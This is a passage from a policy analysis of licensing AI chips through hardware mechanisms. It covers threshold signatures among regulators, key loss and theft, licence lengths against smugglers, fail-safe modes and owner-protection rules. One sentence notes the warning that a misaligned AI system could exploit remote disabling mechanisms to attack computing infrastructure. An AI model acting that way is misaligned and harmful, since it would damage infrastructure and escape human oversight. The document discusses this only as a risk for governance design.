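Petrie would have the regulator check owners and sign licences, and have the manufacturer deliver the licences from its existing servers. The manufacturer could not approve a chip by itself, but it could delay a licence, so owners should also be able to get licences directly from the regulator.

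The manufacturer would still have some power because it signs the firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each licence could specify the oldest firmware version a chip may run. A regulator could then force owners to install an update written by the manufacturer.

A government regulator has a public duty, and courts can review its decisions. But Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that licences for individual chips would give a government much more power over particular users. A region lock would give it less power, because officials could control where chips worked but could not single out one company's chips in a permitted city. Sastry and colleagues add that powerful companies may try to use the state's control over computing for their own ends.

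*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes government control at the chip level, calling it at least a security vulnerability and at worst a way to watch all AI computing. The security objection applies to any licence. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system, could use a remote disabling mechanism to attack computing infrastructure. Surveillance is mainly a concern with chips that inspect their own workloads, because a licence that only counts clock cycles reveals little about what the owner is doing.

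Giving the only key to an international body would not remove these problems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would allow a treaty body to issue licences, with renewals approved automatically in normal conditions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions having the other party to a treaty sign the licences, which is more uncomfortable because one country's data centres would then depend on a rival's approval. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, favours rules that several parties agree on and firmware renewals that several parties sign, but it does not name the parties.

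### Requiring two signatures out of three

In threshold signing, a chip accepts a licence only if enough approved bodies have signed it. Suppose a chip stores the public keys of a regulator, an independent auditor and an allied government's agency, and requires two signatures. No single body can then license the chip, or block a licence that the other two are willing to sign. If the chip required all three signatures, any one body could block a licence.

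In the sample code in *Technical Options*, the chip counts only signatures from signers on its list, and only one from each, so nobody can meet the threshold by signing twice.

The threshold also determines how well the system withstands the theft and loss of keys. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of being stolen and a 1% chance of being permanently lost in a year, and that these events are independent.

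| Signatures required | Refusals needed to block a licence | Yearly chance that a thief can sign licences | Yearly chance that lost keys stop all licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring signatures from two of three bodies is about 30 times safer against both dangers than relying on a single key. The benefit would be much smaller if all three bodies kept their keys in devices with the same flaw, or if one government could give orders to two of them.

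Some proposals would require unanimous approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it. Sastry and colleagues compare shared control to the locks on nuclear weapons, which require more than one authorised person, but warn that it could give enormous power to each party with a veto. The nuclear comparison fits unanimity better than it fits everyday licensing, because a weapon should stay locked if anyone is in doubt, while most AI chips do harmless work.

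Aarne and Petrie warn that if the rules on a chip expired every three months, a state with a veto could refuse to sign the next version until the others made concessions. It could do even more damage if it had secretly learned to unlock its own chips, because its refusal would then disable only everyone else's. They propose requiring every party's signature for new rules but only a majority's to extend the current ones.

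This solution has weaknesses too. If three parties held keys, two could still refuse an extension and put pressure on the third. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each party's key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions, but the details need more research.

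They also suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. This would protect owners against one hostile government, but it would defeat export controls if one of those states were receiving smuggled chips. For export controls, requiring two signatures out of three seems better, provided that the three bodies answer to different people and the manufacturer is not one of them.

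### Replacing a lost or stolen key

Replacing a key is easier after a loss than after a theft. In Petrie's 2024 design, the manufacturer could release firmware containing a new regulator's key, and owners whose chips had stopped would want to install it. After a theft, honest owners would install the update too, but a smuggler with forged licences could keep the old firmware, which would still accept them.

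Petrie's 2025 design puts the public key in the chip's wiring, so nobody could replace it. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a stolen key. If a manufacturer divided five million chips into 100 equal batches, one stolen key would expose 50,000 chips. The keys would need separate storage, since a thief who broke into a single vault might copy all 100.

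### Should a chip stop when licences stop arriving?

A chip that halts without a licence protects against diversion, but it can also stop working for a lawful owner if the issuer's servers fail. A chip that keeps running without a licence avoids this problem, but smugglers can use it too. The chip cannot determine the right response by itself because it cannot distinguish a refused licence from a broken connection.

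Licence length changes who bears the risk. Suppose the issuer tops up each chip's allowance to the full length of a licence once a day, and the chips run constantly. The last column of the table covers a smuggler who wants to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion operations a second.

| Licence length | Outage a lawful owner can always survive | Longest a diverted chip can run after renewals stop | Share of the training run the smuggler can complete |
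|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 6 days | 7 days | 2% |
| 30 days | 29 days | 30 days | 10% |
| 90 days | 89 days | 90 days | 31% |

Each day added to a licence protects the owner for longer but also gives the smuggler another day of computing. The smuggler would need about 290 days to finish the training run, though, so even a 90-day licence would interrupt it. Running a stolen model might take only a few chips and a few days, which even a 7-day licence would do little to prevent. Licences of a month or more therefore seem reasonable for a rule aimed mainly at very large training runs, as long as owners cannot stockpile them.

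*Technical Options* points out another drawback of long licences: an owner with a three-month licence can ignore a new rule or security fix for up to three months. The paper suggests making frequent renewals easier with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. A secure data centre could then receive licences without any risk of information leaking out by the same route. This would not work with Petrie's 2025 design, because the chip must send out a random number before it can get an approval.

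Chips without a current licence could also fall back to limited operation. Aarne and Petrie describe a guaranteed minimum, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip could still do any computation as part of a small enough group of chips, or keep running a model that the authorities had already approved. A hospital could keep using an approved diagnostic model while it disputed the licence with the issuer. They expect the guaranteed minimum to be very hard to build into early versions. If officials could never revoke it, they could not force owners to fix a security flaw in it.

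The flexHEG memo lists nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperature, as one option for permanently disabling a chip after tampering. A circuit would prevent ignition only while it had power, so an honest owner whose backup power failed would lose the chip. Because no appeal could restore it, a design like this would need a very low rate of false alarms.

### Rules that would protect owners

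Disputes over phones, tractors and printers suggest six rules for chip licensing. None of the precedents in the table covers AI chip licences, so applying them to chips is an inference, even where the rule itself is well established. The five-day deadline is only an example.

| Rule | How an outsider could test it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access to pairing tools | Independent repairers get replacement chips approved as quickly as the manufacturer's staff do | The Deere order and several state repair laws |
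| Transfer on resale | A buyer who passes the checks gets licences on the seller's terms, without a transfer fee | Only voluntary steps, such as Apple accepting some used parts |
| Deadlines and appeals | The issuer gives written reasons within five working days, and a separate body hears appeals | Mostly an inference |
| No commercial conditions | The issuer publishes every ground for refusal, and none of them protects a company's sales | An inference |
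| Release when support ends | An independent body can free the chips if the issuer closes | Only voluntary steps, such as Nvidia removing its mining limit |
| Outside supervision | The issuer reports its refusals, delays and outages, and inspectors can check its records | The Deere order |

The security objection to equal access is that a dishonest repairer could use the tool to build an unauthorised group of chips, so independent repairers would have to account for every chip they replaced. The manufacturer's own technicians should have to do the same, or the manufacturer could use the requirement to slow down its competitors.

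Smugglers often work through companies that buy chips legally and resell them, so an issuer has good reason to check each new owner. Approving buyers in advance could make these checks faster. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes Validated End User, a US programme from 2007 that lets approved foreign companies receive certain controlled goods without a separate export permit each time, provided they accept monitoring. An issuer could keep a similar list of approved buyers for used chips, but joining it would have to be affordable for small refurbishers, who buy and sell many of the older machines.

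Chandra and colleagues recommend that a halt should be a pause followed by a review with due process, not an instant kill switch. In their scheme, people could challenge a finding that an AI agent had caused harm, then appeal to a slower and more trusted body. Sastry and colleagues also recommend allowing court review. But advance notice would give a smuggler time to move the chips, and the evidence may be secret. An issuer with evidence of diversion could suspend a licence at once, as long as a judge with access to that evidence reviewed the decision soon afterwards.

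In ordinary disputes, the issuer should keep sending short licences until the appeal is over. If it stopped, and the appeal took 30 days while the last licence ran for only 7, an owner who won would still have lost at least 23 days of computing.

The Chip Security Act offers only limited support for this rule. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the act as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process. But the clause on kill switches, as quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, limits only what officials can demand, so it would give an owner no right to appeal a manufacturer's own lock.

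An unpaid bill or a breach of the manufacturer's terms can be an early sign that a customer is a front company, so a complete ban on considering them in licensing decisions could exclude useful evidence. The manufacturer could report them to the regulator, which would decide whether they suggested diversion. A late payment alone would not be a reason to refuse a licence. Any fee should cover only the cost of issuing licences, because an owner who depends on a chip might pay far more to keep it running.

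This rule also has to cover firmware. If a licence requires a recent version, a manufacturer could put a new commercial restriction in the same update as an urgent security fix, and owners would have to accept both. HP has used firmware updates to block other companies' cartridges. Manufacturers should have to release security fixes separately from commercial restrictions.

How to remove the licence requirement from an old chip depends on the chip's design. With Petrie's firmware version, the manufacturer could publish a final update without the licence check and leave a signed copy with an escrow agent in case the company failed. No update can remove the check from the 2025 version, because it is part of the circuits. Someone would have to keep signing approvals or publish the private key. Publishing the key would unlock every chip that used it, which is another reason to give each batch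 its own key.

Release would also unlock smuggled chips, and old chips in large numbers can still do a lot of computing. An issuer could therefore wait until export rules no longer covered that chip model. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing the list of controlled technologies at least once a year, which would give officials a regular chance to decide whether to release it. If a chip model still seemed too dangerous to release, the government should have to keep the licence service running.

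For supervision, Sastry and colleagues suggest internal inspectors, public reports and an advocate for consumers within the regulator. Detailed licence records would show how many chips each company had and perhaps where they were, information that would interest foreign spies and competitors. The issuer could publish only totals and let inspectors examine individual cases on its own premises.

Inspectors should check the chips as well, since a hidden flaw could let one party block or forge licences regardless of who officially held the keys. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing about one in 1,000 finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them.
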